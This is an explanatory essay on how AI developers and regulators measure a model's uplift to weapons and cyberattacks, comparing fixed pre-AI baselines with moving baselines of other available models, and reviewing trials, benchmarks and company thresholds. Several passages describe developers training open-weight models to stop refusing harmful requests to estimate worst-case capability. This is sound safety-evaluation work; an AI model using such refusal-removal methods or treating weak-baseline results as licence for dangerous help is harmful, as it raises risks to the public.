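# Measuring AI weapons uplift when other models keep improving: absolute and marginal thresholds

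## What weapons uplift means and why it needs a baseline

Weapons uplift is the help an AI model gives someone trying to build a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, compared with what the same person could do without the model. Large AI developers test for it, and most promise stronger protections once a model passes some limit. The comparison depends on what "without the model" means, because a person who lacks one model still has internet search, textbooks and, by now, other capable models that anyone can download.

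The choice of baseline can determine whether a model looks dangerous, as Beam, a downloadable model from Reflection AI, illustrates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives its score on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a set of 200 questions on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, as 48.5%. Kimi K3, another downloadable model, scored 59.3%, and the human reference score is 33%, which is above the median for expert biologists. Consider a hypothetical trial in which volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one, and 10% succeed with internet search alone, 25% with Beam, and 30% with Kimi K3. Beam looks dangerous compared with internet search because it raises the success rate by 15 percentage points, but releasing it looks harmless when the baseline is Kimi K3, which has a success rate 5 points higher than Beam's. Reflection AI compared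 Beam with other downloadable models and rated it "Limited" for biological weapons, meaning that it does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable models.

### The terms

*Uplift* is how much using a model raises a person's or group's chance of causing a specified harm, compared with a stated *baseline*. The baseline is the tools, information and models that testers assume the person or group would have anyway. A *pre-AI baseline* leaves out modern AI models. It might consist of internet search and textbooks. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives the example of 2023-level technology. A pre-AI baseline is usually also a *fixed baseline*, frozen at a stated date. A *moving baseline* includes the most capable other models available on the day of the test, so it rises whenever someone releases a better one. Some authors call this a post-AI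 baseline.

An *absolute threshold* limits what a model enables, regardless of what other models can do. A *marginal threshold* limits how much a model adds to a baseline that moves as other models improve. Absolute thresholds often involve a comparison too. A limit of "10 points above internet search as of 2023" is absolute because new releases elsewhere don't change it. In the invented trial, Beam would exceed that limit but stay within a marginal limit of 10 points above the best downloadable model. Either result is a *finding*, a recorded judgement that a model does or does not exceed a threshold, made on a given date with given tests. For a marginal threshold, testers also need a *reference set*, a list naming the models and tools that represent the alternatives. Reflection AI's reference set contained twelve open models.

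Whether a model can ever drop out of the baseline depends on how people get access to it. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights and offers access only through a service that it can monitor, restrict or withdraw. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the release of weights irreversible, because a developer that stops offering the file still cannot revoke existing copies.

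*Safeguards* are measures that limit misuse or theft of a model, such as refusals, monitoring, access checks and protection of its weights. Few of them still work after the weights are openly released. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines tested its open-weight model Inkling. Because users can train a model to stop refusing, the company made versions that comply with harmful requests and ran the weapons-related tests on those.

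That exercise is a form of *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Small details can affect the results. In Reflection AI's comparison, some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, and the scoring software treated their answers as missing. Those models would have looked weaker than they are if the testers hadn't removed the sign. Testers underestimate a new model's uplift if they elicit that model poorly, and overestimate it if they elicit the baseline models poorly.

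### From uplift to expected harm

A person's chance of success is only one part of the harm to expect. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

H = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm per success, in deaths or dollars or whatever unit suits. The harm that a model adds is the difference between the case with it (subscript 1) and the baseline case (subscript 0):

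ΔH = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

Uplift in the strict sense is the increase in an attempt's chance of success from P₀ without the model to P₁ with it. In an invented example, ten attempts a year each have a 1% chance of success and each success kills 1,000 people, which gives 100 expected deaths a year. A model that doubles the chance of success raises expected deaths to 200. If it also leads more people to try, and attempts rise from ten to fifteen, expected deaths reach 300. A test that gives volunteers a task and counts successes can detect the doubling but not the extra attempts.

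How a model is released also matters. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model the public uses through the developer's service and lower for restricted access. It can be above 1 for open weights, since people can copy the model, alter it and remove its safety training. These values are the paper's own illustrative guesses.

The probability P usually covers several stages. An attack may require planning, materials, production and use, and the whole attempt fails if any one of these fails. Let p₁ be the chance of getting through the opening stage, p₂ the chance of getting through the next one given that success, and so on. The chance of completing all k stages is then their product:

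P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If planning has a 50% chance of success, obtaining materials 20%, production 10% and use 50%, the overall chance is 0.5%. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise the overall chance to 1%, and better planning advice could not raise it further. Help at a single stage can multiply the overall chance by at most one divided by that stage's starting probability. If planning had started at 90%, perfect advice would have increased the overall chance by only about a ninth. Help that raised production from 10% to 40% would quadruple the overall chance.

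This arithmetic underlies a common reply to warnings about AI and biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be a major barrier to such attacks, and that stronger interventions may be available at later stages. They cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not significantly increase access to the necessary information compared with the internet. The reply depends on the assumption that models help only with information. A model that can coach a novice through a failed experiment also helps with production, the stage with the most room for improvement in the example above. Trials with people are needed to establish whether a model can do this, because question-and-answer scores cannot. Reflection AI cautions, for example, that its molecular biology result does not show whether Beam would improve a user's laboratory performance.

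Cyberattacks have no comparable physical stage. Anterola and colleagues draw on a test range in which an AI agent must complete 32 steps of an attack on a corporate network. If an agent had a 90% chance at each of 32 required steps, it would complete the chain about 3% of the time; at 99% per step, it would do so about 72% of the time. A modest gain at every step can therefore raise the overall chance of success far more than a large gain at one step. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the formula simplifies by using the same stage probabilities for skilled and unskilled attackers and by ignoring correlation between stages.

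### Two quantities that go by the name "marginal"

A model's "marginal uplift" can mean either of two numbers. The model's *lead* is how much better a person does with it than with the best alternative. Its *contribution* is how much better a person does with the model and the alternatives together than with the alternatives alone. A hypothetical attack with two necessary stages shows how much these numbers can differ.

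| Tools the person has | Planning | Production | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Existing open-weight model | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| New model | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Both, each used where it is better | 50% | 30% | 15% |

The new model's lead is minus 1 point, but its contribution is plus 5 points, which raises the chance of a successful attack by half. A regulator who looked only at the lead would approve the model. If the two models had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses, both numbers would be close to zero and the distinction would not matter. Contribution is never smaller than lead for a person who picks the better model for each task, because someone with both models can always ignore one.

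There is some evidence that combinations of models matter. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, think a second risky model would probably give a malicious user some additional benefit, and cite earlier research on how adversaries can combine models that are safe on their own. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, cite a result in which a coalition of open models outperformed a single one, and warn that testing models one at a time may understate the risk.

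Real attackers may also not know which available model is the most dangerous and may use a better-known one instead, as Williams and colleagues note. If an attacker has never heard of the existing model in the table, their baseline is no AI at all, and the new model adds the full 7 points.

Ranking models by benchmark scores, with each model tested alone, can show only how far one model is ahead of the others. Thinking Machines went somewhat further when it assessed Inkling. The company held that not advancing the frontier of dangerous capability was important but not sufficient. It also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, customisability or handling of images and audio would make existing capabilities easier to use. Measuring a new model's contribution directly would mean giving testers the model and its rivals together.

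### Where the comparison came from

The debate over open-weight models took up marginal risk through a framework that Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024. They define marginal risk as the additional risk society bears because of such models, relative to "pre-existing technologies, closed models, or other relevant reference points". The framework's six steps are naming the threat and the likely attackers, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, gathering evidence of added risk, considering how easily defences could adapt, and setting out the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When the researchers applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. A recurring gap was the lack of a comparison with existing sources. For example, a study might show that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous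 pathogens without asking how much of it was already on the web.

They also worked through two cases, judging the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent. They based the software judgement on the models of early 2024. Two years later, Anthropic reported that a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers.

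That paper's definition lists both older technology and other AI models as possible reference points, so the analyst has to choose the baseline. Within months, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) asked whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether to count the company's own or only its competitors'. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers have not converged on an answer.

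European transport regulation has an older, similar rule known by the French acronym GAMAB, for "globally at least as good". As Williams and colleagues report, it requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The analogy with AI is loose for two reasons. When a new signalling system replaces an old one, comparing the two shows whether passengers will be safer, but a new AI model usually joins the models already in circulation, so what it adds to the total risk matters as well as its lead over them. Also, each system that passes the transport rule leaves the standard unchanged or makes it stricter, whereas a baseline that rises as AI models become more capable makes the standard looser, and small permitted increases in risk can accumulate.

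Analysts keep using relative measures despite these defects because total risk is so hard to estimate. Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and that there is little data on them. The same difficulty arises with ordinary software. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose comparing a new AI system with the process it would replace, because the true outcomes for both are often delayed, costly to establish or unknowable.

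The product formula shows why this works. If a model raises the chance of getting through planning from 50% to 90% and changes nothing else, it multiplies the overall chance by 1.8, because the unknown chances of success at the later stages cancel out. The difference in percentage points still depends on those chances. If the later stages together succeed 1% of the time, the model adds 0.4 percentage points; if they succeed once in 100,000 attempts, it adds 0.0004. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that a threshold should refer to the difference, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A defensible marginal threshold therefore still needs some estimate of the underlying risk.

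*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from that estimate, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement to work out the risk without language models before adding their effect. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues adopt a baseline of about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support a numerical threshold.

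## How uplift is measured against a baseline

The limited evidence on AI and biological weapons comes mostly from trials in which people attempt a task with or without a model, comparisons of benchmark scores, and tests of models that a developer has retrained to be dangerous. Each method approximates the baseline in a different way.

### Trials with people

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure uplift. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, usually novices, and randomly assign each person to a group with the model or a control group without it. The baseline is whatever the control group is allowed to use. Everyone attempts the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and assessors grade the results without knowing who had the model. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so the difference between their success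 rates estimates uplift.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests). The other 76 had only the internet, and a firewall blocked every language-model tool the researchers knew of, including the AI summaries in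 search results. This control group therefore served as a pre-AI baseline.

The main endpoint was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with internet only (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

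So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect an effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the control group's actual success rate, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time and a tripling about 73% of the time.

An analysis chosen after the trial pooled the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. It estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task of this sort by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is weaker evidence than the planned analysis, but the data on partial progress are consistent with it. Participants with AI access were ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. They also grew cells successfully more often (68.8% against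 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and about six days sooner. The AI models helped less with DNA assembly, for which they often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

"No significant difference" is thus a poor summary of the trial. The trial is reasonable evidence against a large effect from novices' use of mid-2025 models, and weak evidence for a modest one. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because newer tools and more practised users could do better. But the trial was also easier than a real attempt in one respect, because they supplied a fully equipped laboratory and nobody had to set one up or buy materials.

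*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much greater uplift from models of the same generation. It also compared novices who had models with novices who had only internet search, but on problems solved at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted. The two studies used similar models and baselines, so most of the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 probably comes from the tasks. Someone who correctly answers a question about growing cells may still lack the practical skill to keep them alive.

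A third kind of task is to write a plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of an unreleased model in which 527 non-experts drafted plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that nobody would carry out. One group used the model, and another used a conventional search engine. A crossover group planned with the search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. This design measures separately how much the model helps someone write a plan from nothing and how much it improves an existing one.

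Gupta and colleagues defined "material" uplift in advance. On at least one measure of plan quality, the improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the measure's full range, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The developer, Amazon, added safeguards for that domain, and the model no longer exceeded the limits when the team retested it.

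Setting the rule beforehand stops anyone from adjusting it to suit the result, but this rule can miss important gains when success is rare. Suppose experts put a plan's chance of working at 2% without the model and 10% with it. That fivefold increase would matter a great deal for a mass-casualty weapon, but the gain is only 8 percentage points, which is below the rule's threshold of a tenth of the range.

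Older trials were smaller, and Zhang and colleagues note that some had only eight to ten participants. Gupta and colleagues describe a study by the research organisation RAND in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. RAND used models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Developers have also run trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift in the acquisition of biological weapons, which contributed to the company's stricter safety designation for Claude Opus 4.

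RAND, Hong, Zhang and Gupta all gave their control groups internet access but no AI assistance, so their results are relevant to absolute thresholds. They cannot show how much a new model adds to the models people already have, because measuring that requires a control group with access to one of those models.

Reflection AI ran such a trial before releasing Beam. It recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave ten of them Beam and ten Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with no other source of information, and an expert graded the plans against 14 indicators. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 group's mean would have been about 1.1.

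Reflection AI interprets this as slight evidence that Beam is the safer model, and concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial had no group without AI, so it could not measure uplift over a pre-AI baseline. The low scores are still some evidence against large uplift, since a group that scores close to zero cannot have gained much over any baseline. But samples of ten provide little information about rare successes. One nonzero score among ten people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

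The design also measures Beam's lead over Kimi K3, not its contribution (as the earlier table defines those terms), because no one in the study had both models.

### Comparing benchmark scores

Trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when the models in it were no longer the newest. Benchmarks are much quicker. Testers run the new model and every model in the reference set on the same questions or computer tasks, under the same settings, and compare the scores. The other models' scores serve as the baseline, often alongside a human expert's score. When a stronger model comes out, testers can add it to the reference set in days.

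Whether a model is better than the alternatives depends on the benchmark. Beam came eighth of 13 models on the molecular biology questions, first on a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, joint third on virology, and eleventh on a task in which an AI agent must design DNA fragments. Under a rule that a new model may not exceed the best open-weight model, Beam would have failed on the pathogen test and passed on the others. But Beam scored 61% on the pathogen test and the runner-up, GLM-5.2, scored 60.7%. With only 100 questions, the sampling error on each score is about five percentage points. The top five models lie within one point of each other, so their ranking is close to random.

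Refusals complicate the comparison further. Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers on the pathogen, virology and molecular biology tests. On a set of advanced biology problems, it also calculated accuracy without the refusals, and Beam moved from eighth place to sixth. Counting refusals as wrong answers makes a model that declines dangerous questions seem less capable, although users can train the refusals away if its weights are open.

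Benchmarks also test the model without a user. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so the novices either failed to get the models' best answers or failed to recognise them. A benchmark can therefore overstate what a novice would achieve. It can also understate what a persistent user would achieve, because many benchmarks allow only one answer, while a person can ask follow-up questions, compare models' answers and try again. No established method converts benchmark points into a person's chance of success, so we don't know how much uplift a five-point lead on a test represents.

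Low scores on knowledge tests are easier to interpret than high ones. If a model cannot answer questions about a necessary step, it probably cannot guide anyone through it. A high score shows only that the model has the knowledge, not that it can guide someone through the step.

### Comparing models at their most dangerous

Testing an open-weight model only in the form its developer releases can miss what the model will do after someone alters it. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI retrained the model, it scored above the expert score of about 20%.

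*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI measured that potential before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. To imitate this attacker, they trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, and gave these versions the same tests as the reference models.

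For biology, the open-weight reference models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The closed reference model was a version of OpenAI's own o3 that does not refuse requests. It served as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the public service by tricking it. For hacking, o3 was the only reference model.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
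|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how in biology | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Four outside biology tests by SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
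| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated network attacks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues conclude that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and they call the marginal risk over existing open-weight models minimal. They say these results contributed to the decision to release. They also say the comparison with other models mattered more than in OpenAI's earlier releases because the developer cannot meaningfully intervene once the weights are public.

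This is one of the clearest public cases of a developer using a moving baseline to justify a release, but OpenAI also checked the model against a fixed level. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the retrained gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below that level too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reached this conclusion for biological and chemical risk and for cyber risk. The comparison with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen was a check against what people could already download. If gpt-oss had passed only that check, OpenAI would have been relying entirely on other developers' releases to justify its own.

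The reference set changed during the work. SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so its results compare gpt-oss with only one of the three open-weight models.

Elicitation was also unequal because OpenAI retrained its own model at length but did not retrain the rivals. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals' worst-case capabilities. The retrained gpt-oss with web browsing was in general the most capable of the open-weight models. But on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss without browsing, the version tested in the condition closest to that of its rivals, so some of the apparent lead came from the retraining and browsing.

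This error is conservative for a release decision because it exaggerates the new model's lead, so a finding of "little added risk" still holds. The opposite imbalance would hide a real lead, so outsiders need to know how much effort went into each model before they can trust the comparison. Equal effort would be ideal, but Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to retrain every model on the list.

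A worst case found this way is only the worst that one team managed to produce. The team had small training sets and fairly simple tools, and assembling the training material took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. The method also has the limits of benchmarks, because the retrained models answered questions and nobody used them to do laboratory work. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to weigh absolute risk as well, since a series of releases could bring open-weight models to High capability without any single release making a clear jump.

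### What blurs the control condition

A control group without AI was easy to arrange in 2022, but it is harder now because search engines put AI answers above their results, where even volunteers who have never opened a chatbot will read them. Hong and colleagues blocked these answers at the network and device levels. Zhang and colleagues had their control group use a search tab that omits them.

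Occasional cheating and built-in AI answers distort a trial in different ways. If a share c of the control group secretly uses the model and benefits as much as the treatment group does, the trial will show

measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift

If the true uplift is 15 points but a fifth of the control group cheats by using AI, a trial would measure only 12 points. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 control participants reported using AI tools, in at most a quarter of the sessions. Even if those four had used AI in every session, the measured effect would have shrunk by only about 5%, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues tracked model use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They argue that participants had little reason to cheat, since most people doing the written tasks were hourly staff who got no bonus for good answers.

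AI answers in a search engine reach everybody in the control group, so they change the baseline itself, and correcting for a few cheaters won't recover the old one. Researchers have to block these answers if they want a pre-AI baseline, but blocking them is a mistake when measuring against a moving baseline, because a real attacker would see them.

Blocking can also remove too much. Hong and colleagues let participants read forums but not post on them, and cut off email and messaging so that nobody could get outside help. Before modern AI, an ordinary internet user could have asked a stranger for advice. If such advice would have helped, the control group does worse than the historical baseline it represents, and the model's uplift looks larger.

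Participants also bring what they have already learned from AI into a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites interviews in which 16 practitioners who have run uplift trials describe shifting user baselines and uneven skill with AI as recurring problems. The paper also lists unsanctioned model use by control groups among the threats to a trial's validity. Gupta and colleagues tried to spread experience with language models evenly across their groups. This makes the comparison fair, but participants in the control group still keep the science they learned from chatbots before their access was blocked.

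Ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants did some tasks with models and others without. This design removes differences in ability between groups, but it has a similar weakness, because people may carry what they learned from a model into the next task.

For these reasons, a pre-AI baseline becomes harder to rebuild each year. A later team could instead reuse an old measurement by repeating Hong and colleagues' tasks with a newer model and comparing the result with the 6.6% from 2025. But volunteers would no longer be randomly assigned to the two groups being compared, so differences between the groups could be mistaken for uplift.

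The treatment can also change during a trial. Hong and colleagues' participants received GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the reported effect reflects a changing mix of models rather than any single one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping to one model version throughout. This gives a cleaner result, but it is less realistic than allowing updates, and the model may be out of date by the end of the trial.

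Measured uplift also depends on how well people use the model. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded a picture for analysis, and heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users. When the control group also has a model, skill affects both groups' results. If volunteers are used to the older model but first try the new one on the day of the trial, the new model's measured advantage will be too small.

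Finally, the tests cannot separate models that all score near the top. In Reflection AI's comparison, three of the 13 models solved the DNA design task on every attempt, and 11 solved all ten problems at least once in three tries. Two models with perfect scores have a measured difference of zero, even if their abilities differ widely. Expert scores have become less useful for a similar reason. Every model in that comparison scored between 48.3% and 61% on the pathogen test, above the expert reference of 31%. In Gupta and colleagues' trial, the model met the criterion for expert-level instruction in all four weapons domains, although only the radiological plans showed material uplift.

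Tests that are too hard hide differences just as well. The retrained gpt-oss and o3 both scored zero on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, and most of Reflection AI's volunteers scored zero with either model. A developer can truthfully report "no difference" in all of these cases, but readers learn almost nothing about the models from that result.

### One result, three uplift figures

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites RAND researchers who say that many capability thresholds do not specify whether the human baseline already includes help from AI. A hypothetical trial shows how much this matters. A hundred volunteers attempt a laboratory task with a new model and internet search, and 30 succeed. The trial also has three control groups of a hundred people each.

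| What the control group has | Control success | Uplift in points | Ratio | 95% interval for the uplift | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search with all AI blocked | 10% | 20 | 3.0 | 9 to 31 | about 60 |
| Ordinary internet search with AI answers | 20% | 10 | 1.5 | −2 to 22 | about 290 |
| Internet search and the best open-weight model | 28% | 2 | 1.07 | −11 to 15 | about 8,000 |

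The new model performed identically in all three comparisons. With a limit of 15 points, it fails in the top row and passes in the other two. A developer could truthfully announce either that its model triples a novice's chances or that it makes almost no difference.

In the last two columns, the interval is the range of true uplift that fits the data, and the number of people is how many a trial would need per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. As the baseline rises towards the new model's level, the difference shrinks and the trial must be much larger. Sixty people per group are enough to detect the 20-point gap, but the 2-point gap would take about 8,000 per group, more than a hundred times as many as Hong and colleagues had in either group.

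Trials against a strong moving baseline will therefore tend to find "no significant difference" whether or not the new model adds anything. The upper end of the interval, which is 15 points in the bottom row, is more useful for checking a limit on added uplift. To show that a model adds less than 5 points, researchers need a trial large enough to bring that upper end below 5, and ten or even a hundred participants will rarely be enough.

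## Which baselines company frameworks, laws and international texts use

In the hypothetical trial with three control groups, the same model's uplift was 20 points over internet search without AI but only 2 points over the best open-weight model. A limit on uplift is therefore incomplete without a stated baseline. Some company and government rules on AI and weapons state one, but the baselines differ, and many rules state none.

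The table covers six companies' safety frameworks, which list the capabilities that would lead a developer to add safeguards or hold back a model. The wording for OpenAI comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the wording for Anthropic comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anterola and colleagues and Williams and colleagues reproduce the wording of the other four, in versions from 2025. The table also includes California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable models; the EU Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act; and two texts from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The last column applies each comparison to the hypothetical trial.

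| Text | Comparison | Baseline | New model in the hypothetical trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, lower level | Tools available in 2021 | Fixed, pre-AI | 20 points of uplift |
| OpenAI, biology, upper level, and both cyber levels | None named | Unstated | Cannot be calculated |
| Google DeepMind | "Without generative AI" | Pre-AI, undated | 20 points |
| Meta | Whether the attack would occur without "this particular model" | Moving | Limit not reached, since people succeed without it |
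| Microsoft | Tools currently available, including open-weight models | Moving | 2 points |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, "such as internet search" | Unclear | 20 points or 2 |
| Anthropic, lower threshold | None named ("significantly help") | Unstated | Cannot be calculated |
| Anthropic, upper threshold | Best AI models of 2023 | Fixed, with early chatbots | No matching control group |
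| California's SB 53 | Public information from sources other than foundation models | Without AI, undated | Up to 20 points |
| EU Code, protection of weights | Any more capable downloadable model | Moving | 2 points ahead, so no exemption |
| EU Code, amount of testing | A reference model already accepted as safe | Set by an earlier assessment | No matching control group |
| Seoul company commitments and ministerial statement | None named | Unstated | Cannot be calculated |

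Jide Alaga and Michael Chen found in *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025) that developers specify their baselines inconsistently. The newer texts are still inconsistent, although Anthropic has since added a dated baseline to one of its thresholds.

### Baselines without modern AI

OpenAI's lower biological threshold, "High", concerns help to novices, and OpenAI checked gpt-oss against it. The threshold compares a novice using the model with one who has "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". That date excludes every modern chatbot, so a rival's release cannot reduce the uplift measured for OpenAI's model. "Unlimited" makes the baseline a little stronger, because the imagined novice has every tool from 2021 and not only the few that a typical person would find. Anterola and colleagues record that OpenAI treated both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as High. It treated GPT-5 that way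 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model qualified.

The year 2021 also appears in OpenAI's test for whether to track a type of harm. The harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody can currently cause it in the way described using existing tools and resources without frontier AI. Unlike the High threshold, this test is ambiguous about its baseline, because OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 only as an example. If 2021 is the reference date, the baseline is fixed. If "existing" refers to the day of the review, the available tools could include an older open-weight model that is no longer at the frontier, and a harm could stop being net new once such models made it achievable.

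OpenAI defines its upper biological level, "Critical", without specifying a baseline. A model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment. The first test needs a baseline because the expert might have developed the threat with a different model, but the second hardly needs one because a model either completes the process or fails to.

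The cyber levels also describe what the model can do. A model can reach High by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and it reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Anterola and colleagues classify both levels as having no counterfactual. An absolute reading fits the High definition better than a marginal one, because its examples describe abilities regardless of who else has them. However, the definition also refers to removing "existing bottlenecks" to larger cyber operations, and if a rival's model has already removed a bottleneck, a second model arguably removes nothing that still exists.

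OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so these definitions may not last.

Google DeepMind's thresholds concern expected harm. The biological one covers a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", and the cyber threshold uses the same phrase. In the formula H = N × P × h, Google limits the increase in H, while OpenAI's biological threshold is closer to a limit on the increase in P. As Anterola and colleagues point out for cyber risk, a model can therefore meet OpenAI's High definition without reaching Google's threshold. Google judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below its biological threshold in November 2025, a few months after OpenAI had begun treating GPT-5 as High. The companies ran different tests on different models, so the contrast doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from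 the thresholds' wording.

Anterola and colleagues give Google's counterfactual for the cyber threshold as "without generative AI". This baseline excludes AI but lets other technology change. If a cheap machine for making DNA came on the market in 2027, novices without AI would have it under Google's comparison, and the measured uplift from a model would change. OpenAI's comparison would limit them to the equipment of 2021. The difference may matter little in practice, because researchers who want a pre-AI control group usually give it today's internet and block AI, which is closer to Google's wording than to OpenAI's.

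### Baselines that include other models

Microsoft has the most explicit moving baseline. Under its February 2025 framework, it considers a model's uplift beyond "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models. Microsoft makes this comparison after the capability tests, as part of a broader assessment that also covers safeguards and social and institutional factors. It can therefore still treat a model as dangerous when an open-weight model matches it, but the framework gives no rule for how much the comparison should count.

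Meta's framework, also from February 2025, contains two baselines. The main text sets thresholds by how far "frontier AI would uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, which suggests a comparison with a world that has no frontier AI. The appendix has a narrower definition, under which a model meets the critical threshold only if the attack "would not occur without this particular model", so the comparison is with a world that has every other model.

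The appendix's test produces odd results when models are similar. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would meet the test, because an attacker could have used the other one. This holds even if the attack was impossible a week earlier. The definition is also all-or-nothing. A model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 10% might not meet it, because the attack might have succeeded without the model. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition, and the company may well interpret it less literally.

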